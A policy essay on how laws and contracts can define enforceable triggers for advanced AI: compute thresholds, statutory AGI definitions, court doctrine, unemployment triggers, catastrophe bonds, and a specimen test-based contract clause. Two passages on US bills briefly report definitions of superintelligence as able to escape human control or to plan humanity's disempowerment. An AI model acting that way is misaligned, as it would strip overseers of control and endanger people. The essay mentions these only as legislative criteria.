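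A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. For a typical language model, the figure is about six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

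The model is therefore above the European threshold and below the American ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, points out that a company renting out the computers might be able to check such a figure without seeing the developer's secrets. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, because training the most advanced models costs millions of dollars. Revenue is even easier to check, because accountants already calculate it.

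But the public can check compute only if the developer publishes enough information. When it doesn't, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the figure from the model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations could easily appear to exceed the California threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, a model from early 2025, is 4.6 times the threshold. Epoch AI is probably right, since it shows its calculations. A regulator with access to the developer's records could quickly determine whether a model meets the threshold.

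### How the thresholds drift

The EU meant its threshold to identify the most advanced models, but developers keep using more computing power. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that might be. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By that standard, the European one was already catching too many. France and Germany wanted to raise it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July.

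The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need only 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate, or in less than seven months at the faster one. Raising the threshold would therefore exclude more ordinary models, but it would also miss more dangerous models that were trained efficiently.

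Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had found ways to improve a smaller model after its main training. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves the answers without adding training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's compute threshold nor the one in a revoked US executive order covers this practice.

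Revenue has a different weakness as a trigger, because a company could build a very capable model before it has anything to sell. SB 53's own findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

The EU can correct the threshold's mistakes in individual cases. A developer above the threshold can use evidence of its model's capabilities to show that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These corrections make the law more accurate, but they bring back the disputes about capability that a numerical threshold was meant to prevent.

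From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, aiming for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Definitions based on compute do well on all three criteria, but an economic definition of AGI does badly, especially on the last, because nobody can measure how much human work a model can do until someone has built it.

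### Statutes and bills that mention AGI

The US defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" but never defines it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reprints the provision, which creates a committee of senior defense officials that must prepare a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and study whether America's adversaries are pursuing it. The provision defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

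The omission does little harm, because no duty begins when AGI arrives. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the provision expires at the end of that year. An earlier Senate bill would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, according to Congress Docket. Congress replaced "General Intelligence" with "Intelligence Futures", which avoids suggesting that the committee must decide what AGI is.

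The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence by three criteria. A system must meet all three or be easy to modify so that it does. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and must potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

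Yet the bill's duties start at 10²⁶ training operations, not at superintelligence. A developer that trains a model above that threshold would have to join a Department of Energy testing program, and could not release the model until it did. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only the program's advice to Congress, which would include options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly by nationalizing it. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition to replace the compute threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. This requirement protects developers from a sudden change but could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

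The bill has not become law. *S. 2938*, its page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, showed no action by mid-2026 beyond referral to a Senate committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to give a definition much more force. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit anyone from developing AI that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie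 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

"A broad range" is a lower bar than Hawley and Blumenthal's "most". A prosecutor could argue that existing models meet it, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons. A defense lawyer could reply that the same models can't do most whole jobs.

The proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules. Sanders had used a similar trigger in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. The date of a new law is easy to check, but opponents might dispute whether the law protects the public well enough to end the moratorium.

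### What American courts would require

Suppose Congress made it a crime to release, without a license, any AI system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it prohibits and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess whether it was risky enough. A judge applying the AGI law would similarly have to decide which work counted, how to weight it and which humans to compare the system with.

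The Court did not object to every imprecise standard, and it distinguished laws that apply such a standard to real conduct. Judges are also more lenient toward civil rules for businesses, which can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. An AGI law would therefore have a better chance of being upheld if it imposed fines instead of prison. It would be safer still if an agency first had to notify a developer that its system was covered, and penalties applied only to what the developer did afterwards. This notice requirement would work for a ban on releasing AGI, but a ban on developing it might require the agency to act before anyone knew what the system could do.

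Congress could probably let the president or an agency decide whether a trigger has been met. A tariff law of 1890 let the president end the duty-free import of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose own tariffs he considered "unequal and unreasonable". In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had set the policy and the president only had to "ascertain and declare the event" that put it into effect. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to equalize production costs at home and abroad. It held that Congress can delegate such a decision if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it.

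The Court applied that test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a program that subsidizes telephone and internet service. "Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" is at least as specific as "unequal and unreasonable", so the delegation would probably survive. But a definition must be clearer to justify sending someone to prison than to guide an official.

If an agency declared that AGI had arrived, a developer could challenge the finding in court. Judges generally accept an agency's factual findings if the agency has considered the important evidence and explained its reasoning. But they interpret statutes for themselves, as the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court might therefore accept an agency's figures for how much work AI covers, by wages and by number of workers, but decide for itself which measure the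 statute uses.

Congress could avoid this by choosing a measure itself or by expressly authorizing the agency to choose one. It could also assign the finding to the president, who is not an "agency" under the main statute on judicial review. That would make the decision harder to overturn but easier to abuse.

### Relying on a private test

Another problem with naming a private benchmark in a statute is that the benchmark's owner can change it. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a provision that measured workers' injuries by the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. The association could change who received full benefits by publishing a new edition, and the court held that the state constitution did not allow the legislature to give a private group that much control. The next year, the legislature passed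 a new law that named the sixth edition.

A law that required a license for any system scoring above 50 percent on "the current Remote Labor Index" would have the same constitutional defect, at least in Pennsylvania. The researchers who maintain the index could bring more models under the law by adding easier projects. Naming the 2026 version would solve the constitutional problem, but that version might be useless as a test by 2028.

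A better approach is for an agency to review each new version and decide whether to adopt it. Federal regulations that refer to private technical standards already work this way, since the reference covers only the edition the agency approved. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private nonprofit to calculate figures for the subsidy program because the federal agency kept the final decision. An AI evaluator could likewise run the tests and propose changes without deciding who has to obey the law.

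### Extended unemployment benefits

Since 1970, the United States has used an economic trigger to extend unemployment benefits. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states. When unemployment in a state is high and rising, people who have used up their benefits can get up to 13 more weeks.

Every state has to use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. The extension starts when the 13-week average is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. A state can also adopt a second trigger based on its ordinary unemployment rate. If *U* is the average over the latest three months, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the averages for the same months one and two years earlier, then both of these conditions must be true:

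- *U* ≥ 6.5 percent
- *U* ≥ 1.1 × the lower of *U*₁ and *U*₂

If *U* also reaches 8 percent, the extension lasts up to 20 weeks instead of 13.

A hypothetical state uses the optional trigger and never meets the insured-rate trigger. Its unemployment rate averages 4.0 percent in the first three months of year 1 and 4.5 percent in the same months of year 2. The table shows what happens next.

| Year | Unemployment rate, January–March | Lower rate from the previous two years | Rate needed | Extended benefits |
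|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% | On |
| 4 | 7.4% | 4.5% | 6.5% | On |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.0% | 7.7% | Off |

The extension ends in year 5 because unemployment is no longer rising fast enough, even though it is higher than when the extension began. This happened in California after the financial crisis. Extended benefits began there in early 2009 and stopped in May 2012, when unemployment was still around 11 percent. Congress had temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, but by then even the longer lookback didn't keep the benefits going.

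Despite this flaw, the trigger is easy to administer because the Labor Department applies a fixed formula to official figures, and nobody has to determine why people lost their jobs. An extension lasts at least 13 weeks, and another can't begin until 13 weeks after it ends, so small changes in the figures don't keep switching benefits on and off.

The trigger would suit a sudden wave of AI layoffs better than a lasting loss of work. If AI raised unemployment to 9 percent and kept it there, the extension would stop after about two years, when people might need it most. The trigger could also miss people who never got a first job. Anthropic (2026) cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Someone who graduates and can't find work may count as unemployed but usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

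### Taxes and income support for an AI economy

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes supporting displaced workers with cash, training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay lost when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The support would start automatically when "displacement metrics exceed pre-defined thresholds", according to *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous commentary that quotes the full proposal. The commentary objects that OpenAI doesn't specify who would define the metrics. This is a serious gap because metrics based on layoffs, unemployment or lost earnings could each trigger the support at a different time.

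The proposal also mentions "industry-specific displacement", which Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares to Trade Adjustment Assistance. That program, now defunct, helped Americans who lost their jobs because of foreign trade, and the Labor Department had to investigate whether trade was responsible. Proving that AI caused a layoff could be harder. A company might buy an AI system, lose a big customer and cut 200 jobs in the same month. If layoffs caused by AI led to higher taxes, the company would have a reason to blame the loss of the customer instead.

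The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* proposes avoiding this question by strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance for everyone. This is the most enforceable option, since an agency only has to confirm that someone lost a job and qualifies for benefits. But it does less for freelancers, who usually aren't covered, and for people who keep their jobs at lower pay.

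*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes a tax that would start only after six straight months of job disruption at levels not seen since the Great Depression, and end if people found new work. The high threshold is meant to keep the government from interfering in an ordinary downturn. If unemployment were the measure, even the pandemic would probably not have triggered the tax, because the rate reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 but fell to 8.4 percent by August. Workers could therefore suffer for a long time before the tax raised any money. Companies that expected the tax might also delay layoffs or move profits out of the period it covered.

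Other proposals respond to a change in who earns the country's income. OpenAI would shift taxes toward capital and gains from AI, while AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* describes economists' proposals to rely more on consumption taxes if income from work becomes less important. The natural indicator is labor's share of income, which has already fallen just below half. Neither idea needs an exact trigger, because Congress can adjust tax rates gradually. Companies would have to pay these taxes, whereas joining the Windfall Clause would be voluntary.

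| Proposal | What it would start | Indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cash, training and wage insurance | Undefined measures of displacement | Someone still has to choose the measures |
| The Argument | Ordinary unemployment benefits | Loss of a job, whatever the cause | Misses many freelancers and people whose pay falls |
| *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* | A temporary tax | Depression-level job disruption for six months | Starts very late |
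| AI Frontiers | Higher consumption taxes | A decline in the importance of labor income | Things other than AI can reduce labor's share |

Economists disagree more about what kind of change to expect than about whether to help. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers several combinations of faster productivity growth, job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for capital. A trigger based on unemployment would not take effect if most people kept working but capital owners received nearly all the gains. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) recommends different support depending on whether unemployment is brief or jobs become permanently scarce. Helping people move to new work makes sense in a short slump, but if there aren't enough jobs, there is less reason to worry that generous benefits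 will discourage people from looking for one. A law based on this distinction would need measures of both the level and duration of unemployment.

### Government action without a trigger

Governments can also act without a numerical threshold or a definition of AGI. According to 新智元, US export controls cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, partway through its first run on the Remote Labor Index.

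The government can impose export controls without finding that a company has built AGI or that its model has passed a certain score. This makes them useful when a danger appears suddenly and no existing test covers it. But developers can't easily predict when the government will use them, and the 2018 export control law exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review.

The EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold is more constrained, because the Commission has to apply criteria listed in the AI Act. The American approach is faster but leaves companies with more uncertainty, including about their own contracts. For example, if a partner has to pay a developer only while a certain model is on sale, an export-control order that took the model off the market could stop the payments, even though the model hadn't changed.

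## How to build a trigger that can be enforced

Companies that want a payment or a license to depend on AI progress can learn from industries that have used triggers for decades. Insurers raise money from investors who lose it if a hurricane is severe enough, and drug companies buy one another at prices that depend on whether regulators approve a drug.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money to the insured party if a specified disaster happens. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) compares ways of defining that disaster. An indemnity trigger depends on the insurer's actual losses, so it matches what the insurer needs, but it usually takes the longest to settle because someone has to verify the claims. A parametric trigger depends on a physical measurement,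 such as wind speed or air pressure. It settles faster and outsiders can check it, but it has the most basis risk, because a storm can do severe damage without reaching the required reading.

Losses also give the parties more to argue about. In July 2011, the reinsurer Glacier Re claimed nearly $27 million from a 2008 bond. The accountants couldn't calculate the loss because the two sides disagreed on which insurance policies the bond covered. Glacier Re went to arbitration and later dropped the claim, and the investors were not due their money back until March 2013, according to Artemis' *Nelson Re cat bond saga comes to a close as notes mature*.

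Basing a trigger on outside reports can make lawsuits easier to resolve, though it doesn't prevent them. Investors in the Mariah Re bond lost all $100 million after severe weather in the United States. According to JD Supra, the payout depended on a bulletin from one company that tracks insurance losses and a report from another that models them. The investors disputed the result, but Sullivan (2014), in *Mariah Re Ltd. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co*, dismissed the case because the documents clearly described the calculation and the payment followed it. An appeals court agreed in a brief ruling nine months later, as JD Supra's *Court Of Appeals Affirms Rejection Of Claims Relating To Cat Bond* reports.

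Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026) finds that indemnity triggers, which pay according to the insurer's actual losses, covered almost 78 percent of the value issued so far in 2026, the highest share ever. Insurers prefer payouts that match their losses, even if they arrive more slowly. Reuters contrasts OpenAI's AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which it says have moved toward concrete, easily observed triggers, but that isn't true of the market as a whole.

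But insurers have detailed records of their losses, and investors have learned to evaluate them. Nobody keeps similar records of how much human work AI can do. AI companies are therefore more like governments, which often can't easily add up what a disaster has cost them and are the main users of parametric triggers.

### One storm that missed and one that paid

Jamaica bought $150 million of cover through a World Bank bond in 2024. CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024) explains that the contract divided the island and its surroundings into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for a storm's central air pressure, which is generally lower in stronger storms. The bond would pay only if a storm's central pressure was at or below a box's threshold as it crossed that box.

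Hurricane Beryl hit that July, and the government declared all of Jamaica a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing. Artemis reported a central pressure of 959 millibars as the storm passed close to the coast, rising to 965 as it weakened. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) quotes a researcher at Moody's who said the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones".

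The V20, a group of countries especially vulnerable to climate change, complained that the rigid trigger protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. World Bank officials replied that a bond that paid more often would cost more. Jamaica also had other insurance, some of which did pay after Beryl.

In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa triggered the same bond. The World Bank (2025) reports that AIR Worldwide, an outside firm, checked the storm's path and pressure against US National Hurricane Center data. The firm confirmed a full payout nine days after landfall, and Jamaica had the $150 million by December, according to the actuary Xuan You in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*.

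Jamaica bought $200 million of similar cover in 2026, so it evidently still thought the trade was worthwhile. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts the chance of a payout at 3.86 percent a year, or about 15 percent over the bond's four years. Stronger storms bring larger payouts, but the smallest is 30 percent of the total, so a difference of one millibar can still determine whether Jamaica receives $60 million.

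### Too many conditions

The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017 to help the world's poorest countries, had a more complicated trigger. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that qualify for World Bank lending
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
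- laboratory or other confirmation of more than 20 percent of the cases
- exponential growth in cases in the qualifying countries

Gulf Times reported that on April 9, 2020, AIR ruled that Covid had not met the growth condition, although more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. A week later, AIR found that the virus had met the condition as of March 31. The finding came late because AIR needed two weeks of data for each calculation. The bonds' managers allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on April 27 and finished paying it out by September 30.

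The World Bank reports that these countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid. That makes the payout look early, although countries that test few people also report few cases. *Consider inequality* notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have qualified for a payout. The World Bank did not renew the bonds. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues that this is regrettable because the idea is valuable and the design can be fixed.

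Each requirement that a drafter is tempted to add to an AGI clause, such as a test score, a profit figure or a panel's approval, makes the clause more likely to miss AGI when it arrives. If AGI had arrived and each of six independent conditions had a 90 percent chance of being met, all six would be met only 53 percent of the time.

### A drug approved 36 days late

Drug mergers often use regulatory approval as a trigger. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share, or about $6.4 billion, if the FDA approved three drugs by set dates. According to Claims Journal (2024), the deadline for one of them, Breyanzi, was December 31, 2020. The FDA approved it on February 5, 2021, so the shareholders did not receive the additional payment.

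Nobody disputes either date. The shareholders' trustee, UMB Bank, accuses Bristol Myers of being slow to send the FDA information and to prepare its factories for inspection. BioPharma Dive reports that the FDA had found problems at two manufacturing sites. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2024, but an appeals court revived it in August 2026 (Dunleavy, *It's BMS vs. Celgene investors once more after US appeals court revives*, 2026). The appeals court decided only that the bank could sue (Law360, *Bristol-Myers Can't Duck UMB Suit Targeting Drug Approvals*). In December 2025, a judge allowed UMB to proceed with another claim, over the company's removal of the payment rights from a stock exchange (Bloomberg Law, *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit*, 2025).

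Reducing the payment gradually after the deadline would have given the parties less to dispute. If it had shrunk by 1 percent for each day late, the shareholders would have received about $4.1 billion. Each day of delay would have saved Bristol Myers $64 million, whereas under the actual contract a single day could save it $6.4 billion.

### Leaving some decisions for later

O'Keefe describes several ways to postpone a decision until the parties know more about advanced AI.

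The simplest trigger is an option. In O'Keefe's example, a landowner takes $100 to keep open an offer to sell a property for $5,000. An AI developer's partner could similarly pay for the right to buy a permanent license in 2030 for $20 billion. The companies would not have to agree on whether AGI had arrived, because the partner would decide whether the license was worth the price. Amazon's right to buy OpenAI's shares early had this effect. But the companies have to set the price years in advance, and it could turn out to be far too high or low.

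The parties can also use a standard, such as "best efforts", if the industry has customs to measure it against. Leading AI developers may have common security practices by 2030, so a duty to follow them could be enforceable even if nobody can list them today.

A third approach is a trigger that only requires the companies to renegotiate. They might have to make serious proposals, share relevant information and avoid delay. But they wouldn't have to agree, so the company that benefits from the old terms could refuse every offer. O'Keefe suggests making that company pay heavily if the talks fail.

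Finally, the companies can give the decision to a third party. Besides experts and arbitrators, O'Keefe discusses dispute boards, which are common in large construction projects. A board usually consists of three neutral experts who start work when the project does. The contract can make the board's decisions binding until an arbitrator or court reaches a final one, so a dispute about AGI wouldn't have to tie up billions of dollars for years. O'Keefe's sources advise against naming an expert long before any dispute, since that person may die, retire or develop a conflict of interest. Naming an institution that will choose someone is safer.

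### A specimen clause

The following clause is for the developer described earlier, which has $50 billion in yearly revenue and pays its partner 20 percent of it.

1. An attached list divides the paid work that Americans did on computers in 2026 into tasks. Each task's weight is its share of the wages for that work. Neither company can change the list alone.
2. Either company may call a test, but not within six months of the last one. The developer must submit its most capable system, even if it hasn't released it.
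3. Two independent evaluators each prepare 240 new tasks from the list and keep them secret. Tasks with higher weights are more likely to be in the sample.
4. The system works without human help and may spend no more than a professional would charge. Graders compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The system passes a task only if its work is better.
5. The evaluators add their results together and send all of them to both companies. The system passes the test if it passes at least 259 of the 480 tasks.
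6. The first time the system passes, the revenue share falls to 10 percent. If it also passes the next test, the payments end. If it fails the next test, the share returns to 20 percent.
7. If an evaluator drops out, a named arbitration institution appoints another. If nobody can run a valid test for a year, the revenue share falls by 5 percentage points a year. A company that blocks a test loses it.
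8. The evaluators' scores are final. Arbitrators decide all other disputes, including what this clause means.
9. The payments end on December 31, 2032, whatever the test results.

The clause doesn't use the term AGI, so nobody has to interpret that term. It covers less than "most economically valuable work" because it leaves out plumbing, construction and most of nursing. Testing those jobs would require capable robots and much more money. The companies accept some basis risk in return for a test that someone can run.

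The fallback in item 7 matters because courts are unpredictable when a named measure disappears. Delaware judges might refuse to supply a replacement, but Ohio's highest court filled such a gap in 1990, after a price list named in a contract stopped being published. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges could use AI to predict what the parties would have written. In their experiment, language models identified a hidden contract term 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for experienced lawyers. But the models were right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had made an unusual choice, and almost everything in an AGI clause is unusual. The companies might also object to using a model that one of them had built.

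### False alarms and delay

A well-designed test can still give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a system would really beat professionals at 48 percent of the listed work, and one evaluator tests it on 240 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by luck, is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 240) ≈ 0.032

A 50 percent pass mark is 0.62 standard errors above the true rate, so the system has about a 27 percent chance of passing. If it has to pass two independent tests, the chance falls to about 7 percent (0.27 × 0.27). With a single test and the stricter pass mark of 55.3 percent calculated earlier, the chance is about 1 percent.

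That stricter mark would also delay the trigger. A system with a true rate of 56 percent should pass, but would pass only about 59 percent of the time. The table compares these rules with the specimen clause. Its third column assumes that the companies run four tests over two years and that the system doesn't improve.

| Rule | False alarm in one test (true rate 48%) | At least one false alarm in four tests | Correct pass in one test (true rate 56%) |
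|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, 50% pass mark | 27% | 71% | 97% |
| Two evaluators, each with a 50% pass mark | 7% | 26% | 94% |
| One evaluator, 55.3% pass mark | 1% | 5% | 59% |
| Specimen clause: 259 of 480 tasks | 0.5% | 2% | 83% |

Combining the evaluators' results works better than using the strict mark with one evaluator, because the larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. The specimen clause still favors the partner. A false alarm would cost the partner $2.5 billion, the half of its payments that it would lose during the six months before the next test. A missed pass would cost the developer the same amount but is more than 30 times as likely at these true rates. A developer that accepts this pass mark should ask for something in return, such as a lower revenue share from the start.

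These figures hold only if each evaluator uses its own new tasks for each test, because a system may consistently succeed or fail on the same task, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's. If both evaluators used the same 240 tasks and the system's result on each task never changed, the second test would repeat the first, and the chance of a false alarm would be 27 percent instead of 7. Reusing tasks six months later would be worse, because the developer could have trained its system on them.

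Careless grading also causes delay. If graders got a random 10 percent of their decisions wrong, a system with a true rate of 56 percent would score 54.8 percent on average, and its chance of passing under the specimen clause would fall from 83 to about 66 percent.

With billions of dollars at stake, the companies could afford a much larger sample. Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600 each when people did them, so 10,000 similar tasks would cost around $6 million before grading. A pass mark of 50.8 percent would then be enough. A system with a true rate of 52 percent would pass about 99 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 48 percent would almost never pass. But a larger sample would not correct for a task list that leaves out important work or for graders who consistently prefer AI's style.

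### Dates and narrower tests

The complexity of such a clause is a reason to leave AGI out of contracts. Reuters predicted in early 2026 that a dispute over OpenAI's AGI clause was almost inevitable. OpenAI and Microsoft avoided one that April by switching their main terms to dates. Anyone can check a date for free, and a developer can't bring it forward by training a model or delay it by hiding one.

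Safety promises can depend on narrower tests, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous too, but evaluators don't have to compare the value of a nurse's work with a programmer's to apply them.

The strongest argument against any AGI trigger is that it stops being about AGI once the parties make it enforceable. The specimen clause, for example, tests whether AI can do a fixed list of computer tasks. Companies can instead write a clause about what concerns them, such as revenue or AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This argument is persuasive for most contracts.

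But a fixed date doesn't change if forecasts of AGI turn out to be wrong. Suppose a developer licenses its technology to a partner through 2032 because both expect AGI around 2040, and AI takes over most work in 2028. The partner would have four years of access to a technology that the developer would not have licensed on those terms.

A court probably wouldn't release the developer. Judges excuse a party when an unexpected event makes its promise impracticable or pointless, but a bad bargain isn't enough. In an example O'Keefe takes from the Restatement, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate. The Suez Canal then closes, which lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, but the shipowner still has to deliver the wheat for the same price.

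A cap on total payments can make a contract's end date more flexible. OpenAI would take almost four years to reach the reported cap on its payments to Microsoft if it earned $50 billion a year, but only one year if it earned $190 billion. The payments end sooner if AI succeeds faster than expected, and nobody has to define AGI.

However, a cap does not address control. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 no matter how capable OpenAI's models become. A trigger like the specimen clause is probably worth the trouble only if one side would refuse to share its technology without such a clause, as OpenAI might have done in 2019.
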